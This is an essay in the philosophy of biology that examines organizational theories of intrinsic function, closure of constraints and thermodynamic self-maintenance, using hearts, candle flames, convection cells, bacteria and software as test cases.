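# Thermodynamic self-maintenance and precariousness as conditions for intrinsic function

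## What it means for a part to have a function of its own

In the philosophy of biology, the function of a part is what the part is for. The heart, for example, is for pumping blood. People also talk this way about things they have made. A programmer might say that a subroutine, a stretch of a program that does one job whenever other code calls it, is for sorting a list of names. Either part can malfunction: a heart can pump too weakly, and a subroutine can return the names in the wrong order. But the same kind of fact may not give both parts their functions. The subroutine is for sorting because somebody wrote it to get sorted names, but the heart had no designer, so if it really is for pumping, something else must make that true.

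Organizational theories of function base a part's function on the living body as it is now. Roughly, a part has a function when it helps maintain the system that makes and maintains the part. Bich, in *Biological Organization* (2024), traces the approach to work by Jean Piaget, Robert Rosen, Humberto Maturana, Francisco Varela and Howard Pattee in the 1960s and 1970s, and follows it through Stuart Kauffman to Alvaro Moreno and his collaborators. Moreno and several of those collaborators, including Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Matteo Mossio, tie the idea to physics. In their view, the system has to maintain itself through its own work, without which its parts would fall apart.

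### Two problems and three kinds of answer

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) argue in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* that a theory of function must solve two problems. The problem of teleology is to explain why the part exists. "The heart is for pumping" seems to explain why hearts exist, but a heart must exist before it can pump, and a later effect cannot produce its own earlier cause. The problem of normativity is to explain what the part ought to do. A heart pumps, makes a thumping noise and adds weight to the chest, but only pumping seems to be its job. A theory needs a standard that picks out pumping without depending on an observer's interests.

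The programmer's intention explains both why the subroutine is there and what counts as a bug in it. The same two questions about the heart have three main kinds of answer.

On the causal-role account, which goes back to Robert Cummins in the 1970s, a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the larger system, regardless of why the part exists. The account treats the heart's contribution to circulation the same way as a subroutine's contribution to printing an address book. Mossio and colleagues, who argue for a rival theory, object that almost any system has capacities someone could choose to analyse, so almost any effect can count as a function, including effects that look like breakdowns. Carl Craver, who defends the account, accepts that the choice of capacity rests on assumptions from outside the theory but does not see this as a defect.

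On the selected-effects account, a part's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured earlier parts of the same type. In the 1970s, Larry Wright proposed that X has the function Z when "X is there because it does Z" and Z results from X's being there. Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and others resolved the apparent paradox by spreading this loop over generations: ancestral hearts pumped, their owners left more offspring, and so there are hearts now. This explains why the heart exists and provides a standard for malfunction. Mossio and colleagues object that a function then depends only on ancestry, so naming it gives no information about what the part contributes to the animal that now has it.

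The organizational account keeps Wright's loop but places it inside the living individual. A part's function is its contribution to maintaining the organization that produces and maintains that part. The heart, for example, helps maintain the body, which in turn maintains the heart. Because this loop runs in the present, the account's defenders hope it can both explain why the part is there and describe what it is doing now, whereas the other families of accounts achieve one at the expense of the other.

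### The 2009 definition

Mossio and colleagues make this precise with the notion of closure. A constraint is a structure that channels a process while staying unchanged by it over the time the process takes, as an artery wall channels the flow of blood. A system has closure when its constraints depend on one another in a circle, so that the processes each one channels help to keep others in being. A type of trait, T, then has a function if and only if it takes part in such a circle within a self-maintaining system, S, that has distinguishable parts. The definition comes to three conditions:

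- C1: T contributes to maintaining the organization of S.
- C2: the organization of S exerts constraints that produce and maintain T.
- C3: S is organizationally differentiated, meaning that it makes several distinct structures, each of which contributes to its upkeep in a different way.

The heart meets C1 because it circulates blood, which carries nutrients to the cells, removes their waste, and steadies the body's temperature and acidity. A part can meet C1 even if the body could survive without it. People survive blindness, for example, but the eyes still have a function. Mossio and colleagues account for this with regimes of self-maintenance, the different specific ways in which a member of a class can maintain itself. A sighted person relies on vision to find food and move about. Someone who loses their sight has to shift to another regime, which shows that their eyes were contributing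 to the earlier one. No such alternative exists for the heart, since every human regime needs circulating blood.

The heart meets C2 because the body builds it, feeds it and renews its tissue. C2 excludes things that help keep an animal alive but that the animal does not make. The 2009 paper gives oxygen, food and gravity as examples. Mossio and colleagues call these useful but deny that they have functions. An animal needs oxygen, but that need does not explain why there is oxygen.

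C3 holds because the body also makes lungs, kidneys, skin and other parts, each contributing something different. A candle flame also helps to sustain the conditions it needs, but it makes only one overall pattern, so we can't assign different jobs to different parts of it.

The three conditions answer the teleology problem by explaining that the heart is there because it pumps. If it had not been pumping, the body would have died and the heart with it. This doesn't require an effect to precede its cause, since yesterday's pumping is part of why there is a heart today. The explanation does seem to suit the heart's persistence better than its first appearance, because an embryo forms a heart before that heart has pumped anything. The conditions answer the normativity problem because the parts of a self-maintaining system must behave in certain ways or the system will cease to exist, and this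 requirement is the standard against which a heart can do well or badly. Whether the three conditions are enough to support these answers is disputed.

The conditions sort some typical cases as follows.

| Case | C1 | C2 | C3 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A heart pumping blood | yes | yes | yes | function |
| A heart too weak to move the blood | no | yes | yes | dysfunction |
| The sound of the heartbeat, with no doctor listening | no | yes | yes | irrelevant effect |
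| Oxygen in the air | yes | no | yes | useful, but no function |
| Combustion in a candle flame | yes | yes | no | no function |

C1 to C3, applied to a single heart at a single moment, cannot distinguish a dysfunction from an irrelevant effect, because the failing heart and the sound of the heartbeat get the same result on all three conditions. Mossio and colleagues deal with this by defining functions for types of trait within classes of systems. A weak heart counts as dysfunctional because it belongs to a type that circulates the blood in this animal's current regime of self-maintenance. This seems reasonable, but it requires grouping organisms into classes before calling any trait dysfunctional, and the authors grant that such groupings depend on context.

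If the doctor in the table hears a murmur and treats it, the sound has helped to maintain the body, and therefore the heart. Mossio and colleagues accept that the sound can then have a secondary function in a more complex regime that includes medicine, just as the nose, whose primary function is to warm and moisten air, may have a secondary function of holding up glasses.

In most cases the organizational and selected-effects accounts assign a part the same function, since the contributions most basic to a body's upkeep are likely to be old enough for selection to have favoured them. But a trait that selection once favoured and that now does nothing still has its function on the selected-effects account, whereas on the organizational account it has lost it. A new trait that helps to maintain its bearer but has no history of selection has a function only on the organizational account.

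Reproductive organs are the most awkward case. The reproductive role of ovaries does little to maintain the animal that has them, so they fail C1, yet hardly anyone would deny that they are for reproduction. Mossio and colleagues reply that individuals belong to larger systems, such as lineages and ecosystems, which outlast them and produce new individuals, and that reproductive organs have their function in these larger systems. They also admit that nobody had yet worked out a theory of such systems and that the reply "still lacks adequate justification". This gap matters for artefacts because anyone can enlarge a system until a part counts as functional, and the theory needs a criterion for when that is legitimate.

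### Functions that belong to the system and functions that people assign

A part has an intrinsic function because of the system it belongs to, regardless of what a designer, user or observer wants from it. Hearts would still be for pumping even if a whole hospital came to value them only for the noise they make. A part has an assigned function because somebody made it, chose it or uses it for a purpose. Assigned functions are real and can go wrong, but they change with people's purposes. If an engineer runs a subroutine that sorts names only to see how hot a processor gets, then in that setting the subroutine is for heating the processor, and returning the names in the wrong order may not be a fault.

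A subroutine in a program that prints an address book contributes to the printout the user wants, but it usually does nothing to keep the program in existence, so C1 looks doubtful. The program also did not produce the subroutine. A programmer wrote it, and a disk that someone else manufactured stores it, which counts against C2. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012), in *The Enactive Approach*, point out that people usually draw the boundary of a robot or an agent by convention, according to what is useful to treat as one thing, whereas a living body generates and maintains the distinction between itself and its surroundings. The boundary of the address-book program is likewise conventional, since the subroutine is part of it because someone packaged the files that way.

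A part can contribute to an organism's survival and still have only an assigned function. A cardiac pacemaker helps to keep its wearer alive, so it clearly meets C1. But a factory made it, and a surgeon will replace it when the battery runs low. Under a strict reading of the definition, the pacemaker is useful to the body in the way that oxygen is, and any function it has comes from the people who designed and fitted it. One could try to argue that it has an intrinsic function by widening the system to include the hospital, as with the stethoscope.

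Neither verdict on software comes from Mossio and colleagues. They think it likely that their account will cover biological traits and artefacts together, but they restrict the 2009 paper to biology and leave artefacts for "a future enquiry". Applying C1 to C3 to a program therefore extends the theory, and someone who rejects the result can blame the extension. Bich observes that people produce artefacts "from without" while organisms make, repair and replace their own parts, and that most artefacts can sit idle for years but an organism cannot. These observations describe artefacts as they mostly are and leave open what an unusual one might do.

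### Three physical conditions

C1 to C3 do not mention energy or decay. The physics comes in through the phrase "self-maintaining system", and it is possible to accept the three conditions while disagreeing about what physical facts that phrase requires. The claim under examination is that it requires rather a lot. A part can have an intrinsic function only if it belongs to a system of which three things are true:

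- The system's own activity keeps it far from equilibrium, that is, in a state that lasts only while energy or matter flows through it.
- The system builds its own material parts.
- The system would decay if its activity stopped.

A living cell meets all three requirements: it helps to keep itself far from equilibrium, it makes its own parts, and it decays if its activity stops. Other systems can meet some without meeting the rest. A flame helps to keep itself far from equilibrium and goes out when the burning stops, but it doesn't make its wick. Or imagine an automated steelworks that casts and fits every one of its own components, in an alloy that would last ten thousand years. It makes its own parts, but it would stay intact if somebody switched it off. Anyone who thinks the steelworks could have parts with functions of their own disagrees with the requirement of decay, but may accept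 the other two.

The requirements that a system stay far from equilibrium and build its own parts come from papers on the origin and definition of life. Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno introduced the term "basic autonomy" in 2000. *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour* describes their idea as the organization by which open, far-from-equilibrium systems generate the constraints that steer the matter and energy they need to maintain themselves. In *A Universal Definition of Life* (2004), Ruiz-Mirazo, Peretó and Moreno then defined a living being as an autonomous system with an open-ended capacity to evolve. For them, an autonomous system is a far-from-equilibrium system that "constitutes and maintains itself". They argue that maintenance alone is too weak a notion, since an organism can also "build and rebuild continuously all the components and constraints" on which it depends. *Basic Autonomy as a Fundamental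 Step in the Synthesis of Life*, also from 2004, proposes the name "self-construction" for this.

Part of the motive was dissatisfaction with autopoiesis, Maturana and Varela's theory that a living thing is a network of processes that keeps producing its own components. Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues object that this description is too abstract for thermodynamics to add anything to it. If they are right that the theory needs physics, an abstract pattern of mutual production is not enough for autonomy, whatever the pattern is made of.

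The word "precariousness" comes instead from enactive writers, who hold that cognition grows out of the activity by which a living body maintains itself. Di Paolo (2008), in *Extended Life*, adopted Varela's idea of an autonomous system, a network of processes that depend on one another. He added the requirement that its circumstances be precarious, meaning that the individual processes would tend to run down without the organization of the whole, even if physical conditions were otherwise the same. He wanted to rule out trivial cases of mutual dependence, such as a self-sustaining pattern in a grid of simulated cells, where the rules that update the cells would keep running whether or not the pattern survived. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, count precariousness among the core concepts of the enactive approach.

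The organizational writers had much the same idea but did not call it precariousness. Mossio and colleagues argue that a self-maintaining system must behave in a certain way because it would otherwise cease to exist, and this argument depends on the possibility of ceasing to exist. But their aim was a theory of biological function, while Di Paolo's was an account of cognition and the papers on basic autonomy were meant to define life. A condition that one of these projects needs may be optional in another, so each of the three conditions has to be justified separately in a theory of function.

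The separation matters most for software. A stored program can sit unchanged on a disk for years, and when it runs, it uses machines that people build, power and repair. Di Paolo and Thompson suggest that a full model of autonomy may need a material system whose processes really are precarious and mutually dependent, and remark that a computer "does not typically work in this way". Villalobos and Dewhurst (2018), in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems*, object that a physically built Turing machine, a simple computer that reads and writes symbols by fixed rules, can satisfy two criteria of classical enactivism: its processes form a closed network, and its own structure determines how it changes. They add briefly that someone could design a precarious one.

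The word "typically" leaves room for exceptions, and a design that nobody has specified in detail is hard to assess. A running process is another candidate, which is easy to miss when considering only the stored program. It is a program being executed, with its current state held in a particular machine's memory and processors, and that state is usually lost if the power fails. Does such a process keep itself far from equilibrium, build any of its own material parts, and prevent decay by its own activity, or do the power station and the repair technician do all of that for it?

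## Why staying far from equilibrium is required and why it is not enough

A cup of hot coffee left on a table cools until it reaches thermal equilibrium with the room, when both are at the same temperature. Heat still passes between the coffee and the air, but equally in both directions, so the coffee gets neither warmer nor cooler. A system is in full thermodynamic equilibrium when there is no net flow of heat or matter anywhere in it and every chemical reaction in it runs equally fast forwards and backwards.

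At a fixed temperature and pressure, a quantity called free energy shows which way a system can change. Chemists write it as

G = H − TS

where H is the enthalpy (roughly, the heat content), T is the absolute temperature and S is the entropy. Entropy measures how many arrangements of a system's particles are compatible with its overall state. A change can happen unaided only if it lowers G, so the system is at equilibrium when G is as low as it can go. The fall in G also sets an upper limit on the useful work that the change can do. Wax and oxygen have more free energy than the carbon dioxide and water that they turn into, which is why burning wax can drive processes that would not happen by themselves.

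Heat flowing at a rate Q from a plate at temperature T₁ to a cooler plate at T₂ produces entropy at the rate Q(1/T₂ − 1/T₁). Ten watts flowing from 310 to 300 kelvin, for example, produce about 0.001 joules per kelvin every second. A system with a flow through it can still look the same from one minute to the next if it gets rid of entropy as fast as it produces it, usually by giving off heat or waste. Physicists call this a steady state. The simplest way to tell it from equilibrium is to cut off the supply, which changes only a system in a steady state.

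### Ways of lasting

Graphite is thermodynamically stable at room temperature and pressure. No other form of pure carbon has less free energy in those conditions, so without oxygen to react with, graphite has nothing to turn into. Diamond has about 3 kilojoules per mole more free energy than graphite, so thermodynamics favors its turning into graphite. It lasts because its atoms would have to break strong bonds before they could rearrange, and at room temperature they almost never have enough energy to do that. This is called kinetic stability, and it requires no upkeep. A candle flame, by contrast, is a steady state that needs a continuous supply of fuel and air, and it disappears within moments of losing either.

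A diamond is out of equilibrium but not "far from equilibrium" in the organizational writers' sense, because no flow sustains it. Most machines also last without a flow to sustain them. Nicholson, a philosopher of biology who argues against treating organisms as machines, describes machines as existing independently of their activities. A parked car, for example, is still a car, although some states inside machines, such as the contents of certain memory chips, vanish without power.

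Chemists who study the origin of life, notably Addy Pross, have added a notion called dynamic kinetic stability. In spite of the name, it has little in common with the stability of diamond. It applies to a population of things that copy themselves, each of which may fall apart quickly while the population persists. In the simplest case, the number of copies X changes at the rate

dX/dt = kRX − gX

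where R is the amount of raw material, k is how readily the copies use it to make more copies, and g is the rate at which they decay. The population is steady when kR equals g, that is, when R has fallen to g/k. If two kinds of replicator live on the same raw material, the kind with the lower g/k can break even on an amount that is too small for the other, and so it drives the other to extinction. None of this works near equilibrium, because a catalyst speeds up a reaction in both directions, and near equilibrium the copies would help to take one another apart about as fast as they helped to make new ones.

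Dynamic kinetic stability therefore also needs a flow, but it explains the survival of a kind, whereas the organizational account, at least in its basic form, is about the survival of an individual. A bacterium can starve while its strain flourishes, and on the organizational account the functions of its parts depend on what they do for that bacterium. Dynamic kinetic stability may be more help with reproductive organs, which the organizational account handles badly.

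The account requires a system to stay far from equilibrium, as a flame does, because it holds that a part is there because of what it does. Each atom in a diamond helps to hold its neighbours in place just by staying where it is, and the diamond needs no upkeep. Mossio and colleagues say that in a self-maintaining system, the system's activity is a necessary condition for the system itself. This can be true only if the system would change into something else without that activity. The requirement applies to the whole system, not to every part. A bird has to keep eating to survive, but its full-grown feathers are dead keratin and would last for years after being removed.

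### Convection cells and the candle flame

A system can depend on a flow without helping to sustain it. A metal rod with one end in a fire and the other in ice keeps a steady temperature pattern only while heat flows along it, but it does nothing to keep the fire going. Dissipative structures, the ordered patterns that appear in some flows, are supposed to help sustain the flows they depend on. Mossio and colleagues treat them as the simplest self-maintaining systems and work through two examples.

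Bénard cells form in a shallow layer of liquid heated from below. With gentle heating, the liquid stays still and heat passes up through it by conduction. The warm liquid at the bottom is lighter than the cool liquid above and so tends to rise, but the liquid's viscosity and the spread of heat damp down any small movement. Physicists compare the two tendencies with the Rayleigh number:

Ra = gαΔTd³/(νκ)

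Here g is gravity, α is how much the liquid expands when heated, ΔT is the temperature difference, d is the depth of the layer, ν is the viscosity divided by density, and κ is how quickly heat spreads through the liquid. When Ra passes a critical value, about 1,700 for a layer between two solid plates, small movements grow instead of dying away. Billions of molecules begin to circulate together in cells, with neighbouring cells turning in opposite directions. The rate of heat flow across the layer then rises in a step, according to *The self-organizing fractal theory as a universal discovery method*.

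Mossio and colleagues see a mutual dependence in convection cells. The moving molecules make up the cell, and the cell determines which way any molecule in it will turn. But the heater supplies the energy, the dish holds the liquid and the cooler surface above takes the heat away. It is hard to see how the cells help maintain any of these conditions. If someone takes the dish off the heat, the circulation carries the remaining warmth to the surface faster than conduction would, which if anything makes the cells disappear sooner.

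A candle flame helps supply the vapour, oxygen and heat it needs to keep burning. The example comes from Mark Bickhard, a psychologist and philosopher who has written about self-maintenance since the 1990s. Heat from the flame melts the wax near the wick. The wick draws up the liquid, and more heat turns it into vapour. The vapour reacts with oxygen, which releases heat and keeps the temperature above the point at which wax vapour burns. The hot gas rises, carrying away the combustion products and pulling in fresh air from below.

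A candle flame does not make its own wax or wick, and it needs a match to start it. It also needs the surrounding air, and gravity to make the hot gas rise. Mossio and colleagues still count it as self-maintaining. They say in a note that self-maintenance has nothing to do with independence from the environment, and that a system maintains itself relative to a given environment if it acts on some of the conditions it needs. This seems right, since animals don't make oxygen or gravity either, but it makes the first physical condition easy to meet, because a system can count as keeping itself far from equilibrium even if its surroundings provide almost everything it uses.

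### What a bacterium does that a flame does not

Bickhard calls a candle flame self-maintaining in the simple sense because it contributes to its own persistence in its current conditions, but it can't replenish its wax when the wax runs low. A system is recursively self-maintaining if it can also change what it does when conditions change, so that it keeps maintaining itself. His standard example is a bacterium that keeps swimming when it is heading towards more sugar and tumbles when it is heading towards less.

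In the early 1970s, the physicist Howard Berg built a microscope that moved its stage automatically to keep a swimming bacterium in view, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Physical Life Force Turns Biology's Wheels* (2026). By recording the stage's movements, he traced the bacterium's path, which alternated between straight runs and tumbles. Each tumble points the bacterium in a roughly random direction. If the concentration of food has been rising over the last few seconds, the bacterium tumbles less often, so its runs toward higher concentrations last longer than its runs away from them, and on average it moves toward food.

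The motor that turns the bacterium's flagella, the long filaments that propel it, runs on protons flowing back into the cell. They flow because the cell keeps more of them outside its membrane than inside, and also maintains a voltage difference across it. This takes energy from food, so the cell uses part of its free energy to find more food. In Edge's *The Adjacent Possible*, Stuart Kauffman uses a bacterium swimming up a glucose gradient to illustrate his notion of an autonomous agent, something that can reproduce and carry out at least one thermodynamic work cycle.

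A robot vacuum cleaner that drives to its charger when the battery is low makes a similar switch between activities, but its casing and circuits would survive an empty battery. Recursive self-maintenance therefore requires both that a system choose the right activity for the conditions and that its existence depend on that choice.

This distinction separates flames from bacteria, but Mossio and colleagues don't use it to decide what has functions. C1 to C3 don't require a system to react to changes in its surroundings. In one imaginary case in their notes, some members of a set of catalysts (molecules that speed up one another's production) begin to make a membrane that encloses the set. Mossio and colleagues are willing to attribute functions to the catalysts and the membrane without asking whether the set could adjust to anything.

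### Why the parts of a flame have no functions

The 2009 paper defines organizational closure broadly, as a circular causal relation between a large-scale pattern and the small-scale processes that make it up. A flame has closure in this sense. Combustion continues partly because of its effects, so the paper accepts explaining the reactions by those effects. It also attributes norms to the flame, since the flame must behave in certain ways or go out.

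A flame lacks organizational differentiation, condition C3. Mossio and colleagues distinguish this from material complexity, the variety of a system's ingredients. A flame contains many kinds of molecule, but they all help make a single pattern. In a cell, by contrast, the membrane keeps the contents concentrated, while DNA serves as a template for proteins, which need constant replacement. The imaginary set of catalysts has only one way of maintaining itself while it just makes more of the same catalyst, however complicated the molecule is. It becomes differentiated once it also makes a membrane that keeps raw materials at a suitable concentration, because the catalyst and the membrane can then be assigned different jobs.

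A flame may make more than one contribution. Bickhard lists several, including vaporizing wax and drawing in air. A flame also has visible regions: a dark zone around the wick with a lot of unburnt vapour, a bright yellow zone of glowing soot, and a thin outer layer where burning is more complete. One might say that the outer layer has the job of supplying heat and the dark zone the job of holding fuel. The best defence of the 2009 paper is probably that the zones are features of a single process, not separate structures that the flame constructs. But this defence depends heavily on how one counts structures, and the paper gives little guidance beyond requiring that they be different and localizable.

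Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, later restricted "closure" to a network of several constraints that maintain one another. A flame does not have closure in this sense, because it generates at most one constraint, the large-scale pattern itself. Rider (2024), in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, finds the same narrower usage in Moreno and Mossio's 2015 book *Biological Autonomy*, where closure distinguishes living systems from dissipative structures. Flames still have no functions on this account, as in 2009, but for a different reason. The 2009 definition needed a separate condition, C3, to exclude them, whereas the narrower definition of closure already excludes them because a network of mutually dependent constraints contains more than one contribution.

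Flames may still have goals of a minimal kind. Mossio and Bich think this depends on whether a dissipative structure constrains itself at all, and they report that the literature is divided. Bickhard and Ruiz-Mirazo say it does, because the pattern acts on the conditions that sustain it. Others, including the physicists Philip Anderson and Daniel Stein, say outside conditions are enough to determine what happens. On their view, the "pattern" describes how the molecules move but has no additional effect on them. Mossio and Bich leave the question open. They accept that if flames do constrain themselves, then flames are intrinsically teleological, although they depend mostly on outside conditions and have no functional parts.

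The candle seems to support Bickhard's side more than the dish of liquid does, because putting out the flame stops the supply of vapour, whereas stopping the convection cells would not switch off the heater. Either way, a system can be far from equilibrium, and help to keep itself there, and still have no parts with functions of their own.

### The liberality objection

Garson (2017), in *Against Organizational Functions*, argues that the organizational approach is too liberal because it gives functions to things that plainly have none. He examines three ways its defenders have tried to avoid this result and concludes that they all fail. As he states the basic theory, a trait has a function if what it does helps it persist or helps traits like it multiply.

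One of his examples is a gas leak in a laboratory. A scientist comes to seal the leak but breathes the gas and passes out. The leak persists because it knocks people out, but nobody would say that this is what the leak is for. Another example is panic disorder. A panic attack leaves the sufferer more nervous and changes their adrenal responses, which makes further attacks more likely. Because the disorder helps to keep itself going, the basic theory seems to give it a function, although it looks like a clear case of something going wrong.

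The gas leak is the easier of the two for the organizational account. Garson's summary of the theory leaves out differentiation, and the leak makes no set of distinct structures that maintain one another. It did not make the pipe or the gas either. Mossio and Bich's treatment of the water cycle supports a similar reply. Rain feeds rivers, rivers feed the sea, and the sea feeds the clouds, but the slope of the ground steers the water and the cycle does not create the slope. Rivers do carve their beds, but water would go on circulating even if they didn't. Mossio and Bich call this a mere cycle, a circular chain of changes whose conditions come from outside, and deny that it has closure or goals. Rider gives an example from Mossio and Moreno of balls bouncing around a frictionless billiard table. The motion keeps itself going, but it does nothing to make or repair the balls. (With no friction,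 there is also nothing for the motion to run down against, so the balls would not even need a flow of energy.)

Panic disorder is a harder case because it occurs in a body that is differentiated and maintains itself. The full definition still helps, because C1 requires a trait to contribute to the organization of the whole system, and panic attacks can prolong the disorder without doing anything for the person who has them. Rider adds two points from the organizational literature. First, a subsystem that belongs to a larger closed system does not have closure of its own, so the disorder can't have a standard of its own. Second, the body has regulatory processes that control its more basic ones. If the regulatory processes trigger an alarm response when there is no danger, they are failing by the standard of the whole body.

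This reply works for typical panic attacks, but unusual ones are a problem because Mossio and colleagues also say in the 2009 paper that how often a contribution occurs is irrelevant to whether it is a function. Suppose a panic attack sends a man to hospital, where a doctor happens to find and repair an unrelated heart defect. The attack has then helped to maintain the body that produced it. Mossio and colleagues could answer that functions belong to types of trait within a regime of self-maintenance, and that no such regime relies on panic attacks to find heart defects. But they allow the sound of the heart to have a secondary function in a regime that includes medicine, and they don't say how regular the arrangement has to be. Garson thinks a theory of function should separate functions from lucky accidents, and his objection here seems to deserve a better answer than the definition gives.

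Defenders can also question how bad it would be to find functions outside biology. The 2009 paper leaves that possibility open in principle, but says that every known system with both closure and differentiation is alive. Mossio and Bich expect that any chemical network complex enough to have closure would be at the edge of life. They also point out that rival theories have the same problem. Mark Bedau has argued that some crystals could reproduce with variation and heredity, in which case a theory based on natural selection would imply that those crystals have purposes.

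Rider, by contrast, denies that the theory should have to answer counterexamples. He thinks new conditions only create new borderline cases, and that closure of constraints is better treated as a theoretical model. He draws on the biologist Richard Levins, who argued in 1966 that a model can't have the most generality, realism and precision all at once. A very general model will fit some odd cases, and Rider thinks the proper test is whether it helps people design and interpret experiments. His examples include work on breast tissue by Maël Montévil, Ana Soto and their colleagues, who grew cells in a three-dimensional mesh of fibres and modelled how the cells and the mesh constrain one another. By adding or removing constraints, they could study what each contributed to the shape of the tissue.

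This is a reasonable defence of the theory as a tool for biologists, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether a part really has a function of its own. Mossio and colleagues defined function by necessary and sufficient conditions, and they wanted norms that don't depend on an observer's interests. Rider acknowledges that the organizational theorists mean to describe the actual causal structure of living things, and that most of them have not said they are building models. He also notes that anyone applying the model has to choose a scale. A red blood cell can count as a stable constraint in a study of its interior, and as part of the flow in a study of the circulation. Such choices needn't make the dependence between a heart and its body any less real. But if usefulness to an experimenter were the only test of where closure exists, the organizational account would be much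 closer to the causal-role account, on which the investigator's interests help to decide what counts as a function.

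## Systems that build the parts that keep them going

In Maturana and Varela's idea of autopoiesis, a network keeps producing its own components, and those components set it apart from its surroundings as a distinct unit. A cell fits this description because reactions inside it produce its membrane, and without the membrane the reacting molecules would drift apart.

Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues accept much of this but object that the definition leaves out energy and matter. Suppose a diagram shows A turning into B, B into C, and C back into A. This loop can't run unaided, because free energy has to fall at every spontaneous step, and it can't fall all the way round a loop that ends where it began. Something else, such as the conversion of food into waste, has to drive at least one of the steps, and the diagram doesn't show what.

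Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues argue that energy affects which kinds of organization will work. A system that has to obtain energy needs parts that take it in and pass it from one reaction to another. It also depends on its surroundings in ways that Maturana and Varela treated as secondary. This is their answer to a defender of autopoiesis who might say that a definition of life needn't mention thermodynamics because every physical system obeys it. How convincing the answer is depends on what the extra parts turn out to be.

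### Kauffman's work–constraint cycle

Kauffman (2003) requires an autonomous agent to perform a work cycle, which he illustrates with the Carnot cycle of an idealized heat engine. The engine has a cylinder of gas closed by a piston. The gas pushes the piston out while the cylinder touches a hot reservoir, and the piston compresses the gas again while the cylinder touches a cold one.

The most work that n moles of gas can do while expanding at a steady temperature T from volume V₁ to volume V₂ is

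W = nRT ln(V₂/V₁)

where R is the gas constant. One mole at 300 kelvin can therefore do about 1.7 kilojoules of work by doubling its volume. If the same gas expands into an empty chamber, it loses just as much free energy and does no work at all. The cylinder and piston don't supply any of the energy. They block every direction of expansion except one, so that the energy goes into moving a single object along a single line. For Kauffman, work is the release of energy into a few of the many ways in which matter could move.

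Work requires constraints, such as the cylinder of a steam engine, and making constraints usually requires work. Somebody had to smelt the metal for the cylinder and bore it to the right width. In a work–constraint cycle, the work goes into making the constraints. A steam engine doesn't complete this cycle, because none of its work goes into making cylinders.

In a cell, enzymes do what the cylinder does in the engine. Hexokinase, for example, transfers a phosphate group from ATP to glucose. ATP releases free energy when it loses a phosphate. When ATP and glucose are mixed in plain water, the ATP slowly breaks down and warms the water, and the glucose doesn't change. Hexokinase closes around the two molecules, which keeps most of the water out and puts the phosphate next to the part of the glucose where it attaches.

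The cell then breaks down the glucose phosphate in further steps that produce more ATP than the first step used. It uses some of that ATP to build proteins, including new hexokinase. Yeast hexokinase is a chain of nearly 500 amino acids, and the cell uses at least four energy-rich phosphate bonds to add each one, or about 2,000 for the whole molecule.

### Constraints, time scales and closure

Hexokinase is a constraint on the reaction it speeds up, but it's also one of the cell's products. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, allow for this by defining every constraint relative to a process and a time scale. Glucose affects the reaction but isn't a constraint on it, because the reaction uses it up. Hexokinase is a constraint over the few milliseconds one reaction takes, but not over several days, because the cell breaks down old copies and makes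 new ones.

One constraint depends on a second if the second channels a process that makes or repairs the first. For closure, *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* requires every constraint in a set to depend on others in the set and to help maintain others. Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013) quote a much older version of the idea from Kant, who wrote that the parts of an organism produce one another.

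A simplified bacterium with four constraints shows how this works. Draw an arrow from each constraint to whatever it helps to make:

- Ribosomes, which assemble proteins, have arrows to a transporter and to an enzyme, because both are proteins.
- The transporter, which lets sugar in through the membrane, has an arrow to the membrane, because the cell makes the membrane's fats from sugar.
- The enzyme, which speeds up one of the steps from sugar to fat, also has an arrow to the membrane.
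- The membrane has an arrow to the ribosomes, because it holds in the materials for making them.

Every constraint now has at least one arrow arriving and one leaving, so the four have closure. If the bacterium also makes a pigment that channels nothing, the pigment has an arrow arriving but none leaving. It fails condition C1 of the 2009 definition of function because it contributes nothing. A grain of clay outside the bacterium that happens to speed up a useful reaction has an arrow leaving but none arriving, and it fails C2 because the bacterium doesn't produce it. Sugar and waste pass through the system without being constraints, which is how a system can have closure and still be thermodynamically open.

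Two bacteria that don't interact would also pass this test if someone listed their eight constraints together. The test therefore also has to require that the arrows connect the whole set. With that requirement, the graph gives a way to decide where one organism stops and another starts, which is one of the uses Montévil and Mossio propose for it.

*Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) criticises the dependence on time scales, pointing out that every constraint eventually changes, so a constraint at one scale is a process at another. It proposes mapping which processes make which others possible, without treating constraints as a separate category. This avoids the difficulty, but the paper acknowledges that candles, tornadoes and the water cycle all have closure of processes. That is a serious drawback for a theory of function, which relies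 on the separate category of constraints to exclude flames and tornadoes.

Montévil and Mossio's definition can probably accommodate loops whose parts work on different time scales, since each arrow can have its own. A ribosome may take a minute to assemble an enzyme that then works for days. The definition requires the ribosome to last through that minute and the enzyme to last through each reaction, but it doesn't require a single time scale for the whole loop.

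Investigators can still easily find closure by choosing the scales and boundaries after the fact. *A Matter of Time* (2026) recommends that they state these in advance, test whether the system regenerates its constraints, and then repeat the analysis with other plausible boundaries and time scales. It also recommends reporting how strong the evidence for closure is on several criteria, rather than giving a single yes-or-no answer.

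*A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (2026) puts the idea into equations. It treats a boundary and the field around it as a problem in which each helps to fix the other. Closure is then a fixed point, a state φ that the system's own operation A turns back into itself:

A(φ) = φ

The boundary is the same after the operation as before it. A fixed-point argument shows that such states exist in the model, though there may be more than one. The argument does not show whether a physical boundary would have decayed without the operation. To find that out, one would have to examine what the boundary is made of.

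### From self-organization to basic autonomy

Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues describe a series of steps from physics to life. The first is self-organization, in which many small processes far from equilibrium produce a large-scale pattern, such as a convection cell, and the pattern is one of the constraints that keep those processes going.

Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues think convection cells could be called self-maintaining only in the weakest sense. They reserve the stronger sense for a system that produces some of the constraints that control the flow of matter and energy through it. Such a system can begin to keep its organization steady when something disturbs it. Their candidates are autocatalytic networks, like the imaginary set of catalysts in the 2009 paper before it makes a membrane. Such a network needs a source of free energy and somewhere for the spent energy to go, and Ruiz-Mirazo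 and colleagues criticize accounts of self-maintenance that leave this out.

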